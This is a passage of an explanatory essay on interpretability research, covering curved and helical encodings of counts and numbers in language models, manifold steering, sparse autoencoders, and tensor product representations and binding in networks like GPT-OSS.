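A linear probe can recover a quantity even when the network encodes it along a curve. The probe measures position along one direction, and a curve can rise steadily in that direction while winding through five other dimensions. Similarly, someone who measures only how high a person is standing on a spiral staircase can tell exactly which step the person is on, but not that the staircase winds.

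The size of the errors also gives no reason to prefer the line or the curve. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. The researchers trained other probes with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, which don't assume a straight line, and these had a typical error of five too.

Editing an activation along the probe's direction is risky for the same reason. Lifting someone straight up from the tenth step of a spiral staircase to the height of the fifteenth usually leaves them in mid-air. Similarly, the edit may produce an activation that the later layers never normally receive.

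### Comparing two counts by rotation

Encoding the count along a straight line would also make the task harder. The model has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it encodes on another curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head compares two tokens by transforming both activations with its weights, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. If each quantity were a distance along a line, the head could do little more than multiply count by width, and the product would keep growing with both.

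With a circle, the head can do better. Suppose that each character turns an arrow by 2 degrees, for the count as well as for the width. If a head first turns the count's arrow by another 10 degrees, the two arrows point the same way when exactly five characters remain. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

| Width | Count | Characters left | Count × width | Score after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
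| 50 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 4,500 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 |

The product can't be used to tell when a line is about to end, because it is higher with 55 characters left on a wide line than with five left on a narrow one. After rotation, the score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line's width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights perform this rotation on the model's more complicated curves. Before the rotation, the cosine between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

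One attention head is not enough to distinguish these distances, because its output is similar with five characters left and with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the distances near the end of the line. In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular spaces, and a single flat boundary roughly separates words that fit from words that don't.

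Winding also lets the curve fit many distinguishable points into six dimensions without making any of their vectors much longer than the others. A code with one unit per count would need 150 dimensions. A straight line would need very long vectors to keep 150 counts apart, which suits transformers badly because they repeatedly rescale their activations. The drawback of the curve is that it bends back towards itself, so as two counts get further apart, their vectors become less similar, then point in partly opposite directions, and then become somewhat similar again.

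### Interventions and "visual illusions"

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers set the activation's components in the count space to zero. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere, the kind of specific damage Harding asks for. Then they edited the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count, 42, and adding the average for another count. They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

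These experiments show that the six-dimensional space matters, but a straight line inside it might have produced similar results. The weights of the attention heads, which rotate the curve, are better evidence for it.

The researchers also used their findings to mislead the model. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In listings of changes to source code, they attend to the marker "@@" instead, since a line of code can start after it. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it too, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

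Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters, most of which had only a moderate effect. The few that did serious damage were mostly pairs that occur in code or that separate pieces of text, and pairs that diverted the heads' attention more tended to do more damage. They compare this with the illusion in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

The comparison is useful for understanding misrepresentation. The edits to Othello-GPT put a false board into the network, but here an ordinary input leads to a mistake because the model has lost track of where the line began. Completing Harding's test would require restoring the right count inside the model and checking that the line break comes back.

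### The same count as features and as a position

Gurnee and colleagues call the features and the curve *dual* descriptions of one thing. We can describe a count as a pattern of strengths across ten features or as a position on a curve, just as we can say that a walker is between the fourth and fifth milestones, nearer the fifth, or that she has walked 4.7 miles. We can also describe the attention heads' work as either a large table of interactions between features or a rotation.

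The descriptions agree, apart from small errors in rebuilding the activation, but the one in terms of features is much longer. The researchers call this extra length a "complexity tax". They still think the features are needed. They had first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities, and then found the curve through the features.

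The ten features form a discrete list, but their strengths rise and fall smoothly, and the relative strengths of two neighbouring features carry information about the counts between them. The features therefore aren't symbols like digits, and the duality doesn't show that the encoding is both analog and discrete.

### Numbers as sizes and as strings

Character counts never appear in the text, so a model has to work them out. Written numbers raise a different problem, because the same symbols can represent a quantity or just be a string. When someone dials 911, for example, it doesn't matter that 911 is one more than 910.

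Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One counts the digits that have to change, so 785 is one step from 685 and two steps from 791. The other depends on size:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|}$$

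Apart from a tiny constant that handles zero, this distance is one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The distance from 785 to 791 is 0.008, and from 785 to 685 it is 0.13. A given difference matters less between large numbers than between small ones, as in people's judgements.

The researchers also repeated the test with each number marked as an integer or as a string, in the notation that programmers use. These are the shares of the variance in the ratings that each measure explained, averaged over the six models:

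| How the prompt presented the numbers | Size alone | Digits alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a label | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| As integers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| As strings | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The labels moved the ratings in the expected directions but did not remove either influence. The influence of digits is surprising because these models read every number up to 999 as a single token, so the inputs for 785 and 791 have no visible 7 in common. The models must have learned from text which digits each token contains.

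In the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8b, linear probes recovered both kinds of distance. Distances from the size probe correlated at 0.92 with the size measure, but also at 0.39 with the digit measure. Some overlap is inevitable because numbers that are close together often share digits. Marjieh and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so it is unclear how the model uses either kind of distance.

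The mixture can lead to wrong answers. In another test, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target concentration of 785. Llama-3.1-8b chose the tube with more matching digits in 37% of such cases, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o's error rates were 0.02% and 0.41%.

Other work has found encodings that follow the digits more directly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B and examined the items that respond to years. Most of the autoencoders had some items that responded to years ending in a particular digit and others that responded to the decade.

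A helix can produce a similar pattern without separate digits. The numbers are arranged like steps on a spiral staircase, with one number per step and ten steps to each full turn. The angle gives the last digit and the height gives the approximate size. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the last digit of their sum. Each step turns 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the angle for a last digit of 2. Gurnee and colleagues cite several studies that found repeating or helical encodings of numbers in language models and in small transformers, some of which use them for addition.

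An item that responds to one side of such a staircase would be active once every ten numbers, like an item for a last digit. The items that Bhalla and colleagues found are therefore not enough to tell whether the model has a separate code for digits or a winding curve. The two possibilities differ in how they relate numbers ending in 9 to numbers ending in 0, which are neighbours on the helix but have nothing special in common as symbols.

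### Steering along a curve

If a model uses a curve or other manifold, moving an activation along it should steer the model's output better than moving the activation in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asking Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is the loop that Engels and colleagues had already found.

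A straight line between two days on a circle should go wrong because it leaves the circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle with radius 1 and Monday is at (1, 0), Thursday is three sevenths of the way round, at about (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is about (0.05, 0.22), which is near the centre of the circle and not close to any day, while the midpoint along the circle is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

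As the researchers moved activations along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that weren't next to each other, and near the middle of the line it sometimes went to unrelated words. The researchers repeated this with months of the year, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. On average, the model's outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far from its normal outputs along straight paths as along curved ones.

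Part of this advantage was built in, because the curve passes through average activations for real answers, so the outputs at those points are bound to look normal. A more convincing test worked in the other direction. The researchers started with the outputs they wanted, a smooth progression through the days, and searched for activations that would produce them. The search didn't use the fitted curve, but the path it found matched the curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24, so the curve is a rough guide there.

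Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that the model has to estimate. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers with a certain mean and spread, and its predictions for the next number came to match both. Activations for different means lie on a curve. When the researchers pushed activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions became much too spread out on the way. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. A probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 did worse on pairs of means further along the curve, as one would expect if the direction that separates nearby means changes along it.

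A curve can also coexist with an accurate linear probe for the same quantity. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied how Llama 2-7b encodes the release years of songs, films and books. A linear probe could predict the year. Modell's method, which searches for every smooth function of the year that a linear probe can predict, found several besides the year itself, and a combination of them roughly separates the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Adding the vector for a chosen year to the activation made the model more likely to give a date near that year. This worked best in the first half of the model and not at all in the later layers, even though the year remained readable there.

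### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

A sparse autoencoder learns directions, so it is not obvious how it will represent a curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways it could capture one. A small, fixed group of features could span the whole space containing the curve, with their strengths changing from point to point. Or each feature could respond to a different stretch of the curve, as the features for character counts do.

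They tested five designs of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found an untidy mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*. Many partly redundant items together encoded each curve, and rebuilding it well took far more items than the curve had dimensions. The autoencoders preserved the curve's shape but scattered it over items that look unrelated when a researcher reads them one at a time.

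This could explain some common complaints about the method. If an item covers one stretch of a curve, increasing its strength pushes the activation off the curve, so steering with single items is unreliable. There are also many equally good ways to divide a curve into stretches, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries from the same model.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup the items according to which tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This recovered known groups, such as those for temperature and colour, and revealed a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping the items by direction did not work, because items for different parts of one curve can point in quite different directions. The researchers describe their regrouping as a workaround and want methods that look for curves and surfaces from the start.

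The results also limit what researchers can infer about format from either tool. A sparse autoencoder lists separate items even for a smooth encoding, and a curve-fitting method will draw a smooth curve through seven averages even if the model only ever uses the seven points. To find out whether the values in between mean anything, researchers have to put the model into those intermediate states and see what it does.

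### Applying the definitions

In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, when Llama's activation is partway along a curve from Monday to Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two days. There is no day in between, so the position on the curve represents how likely each day is. They also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simple video game in which a car tries to drive out of a valley. When they moved the network's activation along a curve between two positions of the car, the decoded pictures showed the car at successive points on the hill, so the intermediate activations represented intermediate positions. When they moved it along a straight line, the car became blurred.

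By Goodman's definition, the code for the car's position is therefore analog, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The code for weekdays is discrete, although it also contains an analog code for probability. Character counts are harder to classify because they are whole numbers, and nobody has checked whether a state between the average states for 42 and 43 means anything more than uncertainty between the two.

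Lewis's definition has to be adapted, because activations aren't among the magnitudes used in physics. The nearest equivalent to a primitive magnitude is a quantity that the next layer can read in one step, either the value of a unit or the distance along a direction. The fruit network is analog on this definition because it encodes size along a single direction. Claude's encoding of the character count is neither analog nor digital. One direction tracks the count closely, but the comparison with the line width depends on several coordinates at once, and those coordinates aren't digits.

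Maley's definition fits the count best, since the distance along the curve grows with the count. This condition is too easy to meet on its own, because a path joining any 150 random points in order would also meet it. On a random path, though, no single rotation would work for every line width. The attention heads do use one rotation for all widths, so the model relies on the regular relation between position and count. The count is analog in Maley's sense because of how the model processes it, as we would expect from Anderson's argument about mental images. The code for weekdays may be analog in the same way as a clock hand, which can move in steps and returns to where it started, but these experiments don't show which operations the model performs on it.

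Written numbers are encoded in both forms. Their size has an analog code of some kind, but the similarity between their digits is discrete on any of the definitions, because it doesn't depend on a magnitude that runs from 685 to 785 through the numbers between them. The errors differ accordingly. Probes of Claude's character count are typically off by about five, a small error of the kind that noise in an analog code might produce. In the test tube task, Llama sometimes mistakenly picks a concentration that is off by a hundred over one that is off by six.

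## Whether networks hold structural descriptions

In the test tube task, a model has to encode two concentrations and which tube has which. Encoding both numbers precisely doesn't help if it mixes up the tubes. The letter grids raised the same problem, since a list of features couldn't distinguish a long-footed L from a 4. A structural description can, because it also includes how the parts are related. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether human vision produces such descriptions, and since the 1980s about whether a neural network could hold them.

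### Parts and relations, or stored views

In 1978, David Marr and Keith Nishihara proposed that people recognise an object by describing it as an arrangement of simple solid shapes. A human body might start as one large cylinder. At a finer level it becomes a trunk with a head and four limbs, and an arm becomes an upper arm and a forearm. Each level specifies where the parts attach and at what angle. These are relative to the object's own axis, not the viewer's position, so the description stays the same when the person turns round.

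Irving Biederman's 1987 theory uses a few dozen simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cones and curved cylinders. A viewer can identify a geon from properties of its outline that stay the same from most angles, such as whether an edge is straight and whether two edges are parallel. A mug and a bucket have the same two geons, a cylinder and a curved handle, but the handle joins the side of the mug and arches over the top of the bucket. A list of geons would leave out this difference.

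According to *view-based* theories, the visual system instead stores several views of each object and compares new views with the stored ones or a blend of them. This is a more flexible form of template matching, and it leads to different predictions about rotation.

Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein (1993) flashed pictures of familiar objects for people to name. People named an object faster if they had already seen it once. Rotating the object in depth between the two showings reduced this advantage only slightly, as long as the same parts stayed in view. This fits the idea that people store a description of an object's parts and the relations between them.

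Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman (1992) tested how people recognise unfamiliar objects, some of them like bent paper clips. People learned each object from two groups of views, 75 degrees apart, and were then tested from new angles. They made the fewest errors on views between the two groups, more on views beyond them, and the most when the object had turned about a different axis. Marr and Nishihara's kind of description should have worked equally well for all of these. Stored views would explain why people did best on views between the two groups, since those views resemble both.

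Biederman could answer that paper clips consist of one kind of part, so their descriptions hardly differ and his theory never predicted that people would find them easy to recognize. That reconciles the results, but it also means that each side found support with objects that suited its theory. An effect of viewpoint also doesn't rule out structural descriptions in general, because a description can state relations as the viewer sees them, such as "above" and "left of", and these change when the object turns.

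### Why adding up the words is not enough

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of system to explain thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind, like a computer, stores sentences as strings of symbols, because the symbol for "John" is part of both strings and the same rules apply to it in both. In many networks of the time, a unit that stood for the whole sentence had no part that stood for John. Someone could train such a network to handle both sentences, but nothing in its design would prevent it from learning one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network that did contain symbols as parts would only show how to build a symbol system out of neurons.

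*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand all 100 sentences, but if they learn a new name from a single sentence, only the speaker with the rule can understand it with the other nine predicates. Evans thought that examining the speakers' internal states could also, in principle, reveal the difference.

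What a network needs is a way to record which pieces of information belong together. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. Adding vectors doesn't solve it. Suppose a network encodes "cats" as (2, 0), "chase" as (1, 1) and "dogs" as (0, 3), and encodes a sentence as the sum of its words:

$$\text{cats chase dogs} = (2,0) + (1,1) + (0,3) = (3,4)$$

$$\text{dogs chase cats} = (0,3) + (1,1) + (2,0) = (3,4)$$

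No later layer can recover who is chasing whom, because the two activations are identical. The same would happen with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

The network could avoid this by having one direction for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that this would take far too many concepts. With 50,000 words and twenty grammatical positions, it would take a million. Superposition lets a layer hold far more directions than it has units, so storage may not be the real obstacle. Learning is a bigger one. A network that treats the two cases as unrelated is like the speaker who memorised 100 meanings, because nothing it learns about cats as subjects carries over to cats as objects.

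### Multiplying elements by positions

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, published a different solution in 1990. He gives a vector to each element of a structure, which he calls a filler, and another to each position, which he calls a role. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which produces a grid. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives a *tensor product representation*:

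$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ is its role, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication that produces a grid.

To encode the sequence 2, 1, 7, let the number 2 have the vector (1, 1), the number 1 have (2, 0) and the number 7 have (0, 3). Let the first position be (1, 0, 0), the second (1, 1, 0) and the third (0, 1, 1). These vectors are arbitrary. The three grids and their sum are

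$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix} +
\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} +
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&3&3\end{pmatrix} =
\begin{pmatrix}3&2&0\\1&3&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

The same numbers in the order 2, 7, 1 give a different grid:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\4&3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Without roles, both orders would add up to (3, 4).

To recover the number in the second position, a later layer needs a vector whose dot product is 1 with the second role's vector and 0 with the others. The vector (0, 1, −1) works here. Its dot products with the two rows of the grid for 2, 1, 7 are 2 − 0 = 2 and 3 − 3 = 0, which gives (2, 0), the vector for 1. With the grid for 2, 7, 1, the result is (0, 3), the vector for 7. Smolensky calls this step *unbinding*. It is exact as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

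An activation is a list and not a grid, so the researchers who look for this structure in networks also allow a linear transformation:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(T) + b$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}(T)$ is the grid written out as a list, $W$ is a set of weights and $b$ is a constant. A network that used this format would still encode "1 in second place" as a direction, but that direction would be built from two vectors, one shared with "1 in first place" and the other with "7 in second place".

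The onion encodings in small recurrent networks also fit the formula if each role's vector is a single number that gives the scale for that position. These vectors are multiples of one another, so exact unbinding is impossible.

### Replacing a network's encoding with the formula

Smolensky devised the format for designing networks. In two papers from August 2026, researchers looked for it in networks that weren't designed to use it. R. Thomas McCoy is an author of both papers and Smolensky worked on one, so this evidence comes from supporters of the idea.

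In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky started with small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. In each network, an encoder turns the list into an activation, and a decoder produces the answer from it. The researchers trained the formula's vectors and weights to match the encoder's activations. Then they replaced the encoder with the formula and counted how often the decoder still got the whole answer right.

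The formula needs to know what the roles are, so they tried five sets. These are the roles that each set gives to the list Q, M, Z, C:

| Set of roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | first | second | third | fourth |
| Position from the right | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Both positions | first, fourth from last | second, third from last | third, second from last | fourth, last |
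| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| No positions | present | present | present | present |

With both positions as the role, the formula replaced the encoder of a reversing network almost perfectly. The worst of ten training runs scored 99.98%. Across four network designs and three tasks, the lowest average was 97.3%. The version without positions did badly in every case, as expected, since the answers depend on order. That version worked well when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

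Those failures matter because a sufficiently flexible mapping can match almost any algorithm to a network. This formula is much less flexible. It can't match the reversing network when the roles are positions from the left, even though those roles are enough to describe the list. Extra parameters don't explain the successes either, since the 729 neighbour roles did worse than the 21 combinations of positions.

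McCoy and colleagues then moved to language models. A language model has no single activation for a sentence, so they used the activation at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence might accumulate. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. In seven models, the formula could replace the full stop's activation without making these reconstructions worse. For sentences with varied grammar, though, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on syntax, so the activation seems closer to a numbered list of words than to a syntax tree. Because the decoder wasn't part of the language models, this experiment couldn't show whether the models themselves use the structure.

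They addressed that with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. This time they replaced the model's own activations at every token of the input, in all 25 layers, but left the instructions alone. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in the list called x". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task.

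The choice of roles is also the main weakness here. For each task, the researchers wrote a program that assigns every token its role, and that program already specifies which list belongs to which variable. And a good match doesn't prove that the network distinguishes everything the roles distinguish. If a network used only positions from the left, the formula with both positions would match it just as well, by ignoring half of each role. The researchers accept this because they wanted to know whether networks use some representation of this kind, not which one.

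### Moving a word to another role

If an activation is a sum of bound pairs, a researcher can change one pair and leave the rest. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", they subtract the formula's vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and add its vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. McCoy and colleagues made edits of this kind in GPT-OSS and checked whether the model answered as if it had read the rearranged input:

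| What the edit moved | Correct answers after the edit |
|---|---|
| Two numbers in a sum, swapped | 97.8% |
| A letter, from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| An adjective, from object to subject | 98.0% |
| A phrase such as "near the doctor", from object to subject | 89.2% |
| A clause such as "who helped the doctor", from object to subject | 95.8% |

Across 31 types of edit, including replacing a word or number, the average was 90.3%. These results are better evidence of structure than the replacements, because they separate a word from its position. Edits that followed word order but not sentence structure rarely worked, so the model was not simply reading words in a new order.

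Because each token's activation also carries information about earlier tokens, the researchers had to edit many activations at once. When they edited only the word's own activations, replacing the word with another still worked almost as well, but moving it to another grammatical role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own activations and spreads information about its grammatical role across the sentence.

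### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy ask why so many interpretability methods work, and show that the formula would explain four of them. They trained the formula on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, and on six larger models given sentences such as "the linguist will see the student". Three of the larger models were language models and three were embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search.

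The simplest derivation is for analogies. Write ⟨2 1 7⟩ for the activation that encodes the sequence 2, 1, 7. Replacing the 1 with a 5 changes it by

$$\langle 2\ 5\ 7\rangle - \langle 2\ 1\ 7\rangle = W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_5 - f_1)\otimes r_{\text{2nd}}\big)$$

The other numbers cancel out, so the same change turns ⟨3 1 0⟩ into ⟨3 5 0⟩. Therefore ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ should be ⟨2 5 7⟩, which is the pattern behind "king" and "queen". In the small networks, the activation closest to the result of such a sum was the right one 99.2% of the time.

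Unbinding explains why linear probes work. Because it consists of weighted sums, a researcher can undo $W$, unbind the subject role and compare the result with each noun's vector in one linear step. Zhang and McCoy built probes this way, without training them as probes. In one embedding model, these probes identified the subject correctly 100% of the time, compared with 99.83% for a trained probe. In another model, ModernBERT, they scored only 89.61%, compared with 99.26% for a trained probe.

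A sparse autoencoder can then be built by giving each item in its dictionary the direction for one bound pair, such as "linguist" as subject. With 77 nouns that could be subject or object, and five verbs, 159 items were enough. They explained 96% of the variance in the activations on average, slightly less than the items in trained autoencoders did.

In the activation patching test, the model had to complete a passive sentence at the end of the prompt with the subject of the first sentence. Zhang and McCoy calculated how the activation should change when "linguist" replaced "actor", instead of running the model on a second prompt with that change. The effects of their calculated patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at more than 0.999. That figure covers every layer and token, including tokens before the changed word, where neither kind of patch can have an effect.

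However, all four methods would also work if the network's direction for each pair were unrelated to the others. In the analogy, "1 in second place" cancels out whether or not it has anything in common with "1 in first place". The derivations therefore show that activations are sums of contributions from words in positions, but not that these contributions are built by binding.

The formula's fit doesn't settle this either. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy gave each filler a vector of at least 128 numbers and each role a vector of four. With only 82 words and three roles, every pair could have its own part of the grid, so $W$ could send each one in any direction.

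The formula also fit the language models much less closely, explaining between 64% and 74% of the variance in their activations, compared with at least 90% for the embedding models. Every sentence had the simple form "the ___ will ___ the ___", so the three missing words determined everything that varied. If the formula has found the best sum of the words' separate contributions, the remaining 26% to 36% of the variance in the language models must come from words affecting one another, as when a doctor visiting a patient means something different from a plumber visiting one. Zhang and McCoy suggest another reason for the looser fit, that nobody trained the full stop's activation to represent a sentence.

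### Combinations that the formula has not seen

Evans's test can distinguish binding from a list of memorised pairs. Suppose the vector for C is halfway between those for A and B in both the first and second positions. If the network binds letters to positions systematically, C in third place should also lie halfway between A and B in third place. If the network has a separate direction for each letter-position pair, the vectors for the first two positions don't help predict where C lies in the third.

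McCoy and colleagues trained the formula without some pairs, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. They compared the results with a demanding estimate of chance performance. If three of the six letters are in unfamiliar places, a formula without binding might still place the other three correctly and guess the order of the rest. It would be right one time in six, or in general $1/n!$ of the time for $n$ unfamiliar pairs.

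With several unfamiliar pairs in a list, the formula did well above this level for every combination of network and task except a transformer that interleaved letters. The formula also did so for the full stops of all seven language models and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. As a check, the researchers built artificial networks with and without systematic binding, and the formula predicted new pairs only in the networks that had it.

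Zhang and McCoy found the same in a smaller test. When their formula replaced the encoder, the small networks still correctly processed an average of 94% of sequences with a withheld pair, although one that copied numbers with a GRU fell to 82.3%. For the embedding models, the formula explained 95% of the variance in sentences with a withheld pair and 97% in other sentences. That comparison is less demanding because most words in each sentence were still in familiar roles.

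These tests are the best evidence for binding in either paper. But the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula. The networks had seen C in third place many times. So the results concern how a network encodes combinations it has learned, and provide little evidence about what it would do with new ones.

### Tags, and binding in pictures

Language models may also bind things by adding vectors rather than multiplying them. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied prompts that say, for example, that Alice lives in one country and Bob in another. They found that the model adds a *binding identifier*, a vector that works like a tag, to the activation for Alice and a matching one to the activation for her country. Bob and his country get a different tag. When the researchers swapped the two people's tags, the model answered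 as though Alice and Bob had swapped countries.

Adding is enough here because each token keeps its own activation. If the model had to pack both people and both countries into one vector, the tags would fail just as the sum of "cats", "chase" and "dogs" does, since the total is the same whichever person has which tag. Binding identifiers and tensor products could therefore solve different problems, the first keeping track of items across tokens and the second storing several items in a single activation. Later work by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger suggests that models combine several mechanisms, because tracking items by position alone becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

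The evidence is weaker for pictures. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis et al., 2024) tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP could match "red cube" to a picture of one object, but its performance dropped sharply when a picture contained two objects and it had to connect each colour to the right shape. SigLIP, a model trained similarly, did very well on the visual anagrams, so a good score on them may not mean that a model records which object is red.

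CLIP's failure may come from summarizing the whole picture in a single vector. In 2025, Yihao Li and colleagues trained probes on pairs of patches inside vision transformers, and the probes could usually tell whether two patches belonged to the same object. The probes did less well on networks trained only to label photographs. So some vision models group the parts of an object, but Biederman's theory requires more than that. Evidence like that from GPT-OSS would require an edit that moves a mug's handle from the side to the top and makes the network answer "bucket".

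### Symbols, or vectors with structure

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected Smolensky's solution in 1990. They argued that when a computer stores "John loves Mary", the stored sentence includes a symbol for John, which can cause things to happen. A tensor product representation contains only the total. The grid for 2, 1, 7 has no separate piece for the 1, so on their view the 1 can't cause anything.

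The edits to GPT-OSS are a good reply because changing one pair's contribution to the total changed the answer as expected, and a later layer can read that contribution with a weighted sum. This seems to be enough for a part to count as a cause.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument has held up better. They wanted to explain why a mind that can think one thought *must* be able to think its rearrangement, and nothing in a network's design guarantees this ability. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks that had met the word "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They tentatively suggest that training makes the encoding systematic only for combinations that occur in the data. In a table of word vectors, for example, "queen" may line up with "king", "man" and "woman", but if the word had never occurred in training,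 nothing would have put its vector in the right place. Russin and colleagues are more optimistic about modern networks. They review evidence that a suitable design, or training on many related tasks, can help networks handle new combinations, and suggest that ordinary language-model training partly works like training on many tasks.

McCoy and colleagues compare three positions on what successful networks imply about symbols. *Eliminativists* think these networks make symbols unnecessary in a theory of thought. *Implementationalists* think the networks succeed only by building a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues prefer *limitivism*, Smolensky's view that networks come close to a symbol system without quite being one.

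One of their arguments is that the edits worked only about 90% of the time. This is weak evidence, because edits would also fail if the formula's vectors were slightly wrong or if the model couldn't do the task. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right without any editing.

Another result is more persuasive. For complex sentences, the decoder that reconstructed them from the full stop did better with the formula's output than with the real activations it had trained on. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy was 71% with the real activations and 96% with the formula's output. The decoder must have learned to rely on a structure that the real activations contain with added noise and the formula reproduces without it. We don't know what this "noise" does in the language model. It may carry information that the model needs but that doesn't help the decoder, such as how surprising the sentence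 was.

People also mean different things by "symbolic". Boleda's test in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (2025) is whether a small part of a network has a causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. She calls this near-discrete. In one of her examples, researchers altered the value of a single unit in a translation model, and the French for "supported" changed from the past tense to the present. Such a unit behaves a little like a switch, but a network could have thousands of switches and no way to mark which noun is the subject. The bound pairs are the opposite case, since changing one pair changes every number in the activation by a precise amount.

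The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) that a system can have language-like representations, with parts that serve as subjects and predicates and combine into sentences, without storing them as digits. He thinks human brains have some representations of this kind, and that the evidence about neurons rules out Fodor's digital version.

His argument is about brains, but the distinction also applies well to these networks. The experiments support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that handling structure requires parts that can fill different roles, but not the further idea that those parts must be digital symbols. A filler in a tensor product representation is a vector, so a network could put something between "cat" and "dog" in the subject role, or spread one word over two roles, which a string of symbols can't do. McCoy and colleagues used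 only fillers and roles that were either present or absent, and left the search for such blends to later work.

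## Whether a theory of representation changes how networks are studied

Researchers looked for bound pairs in GPT-OSS because Smolensky had described the format in 1990, but those who found the curve Claude uses to count characters had no such description to work from. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability would progress faster if its researchers worked with philosophers throughout. One way to test that claim is to ask whether a theory of representation would change decisions that researchers have to make anyway.

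### How finely to divide a network

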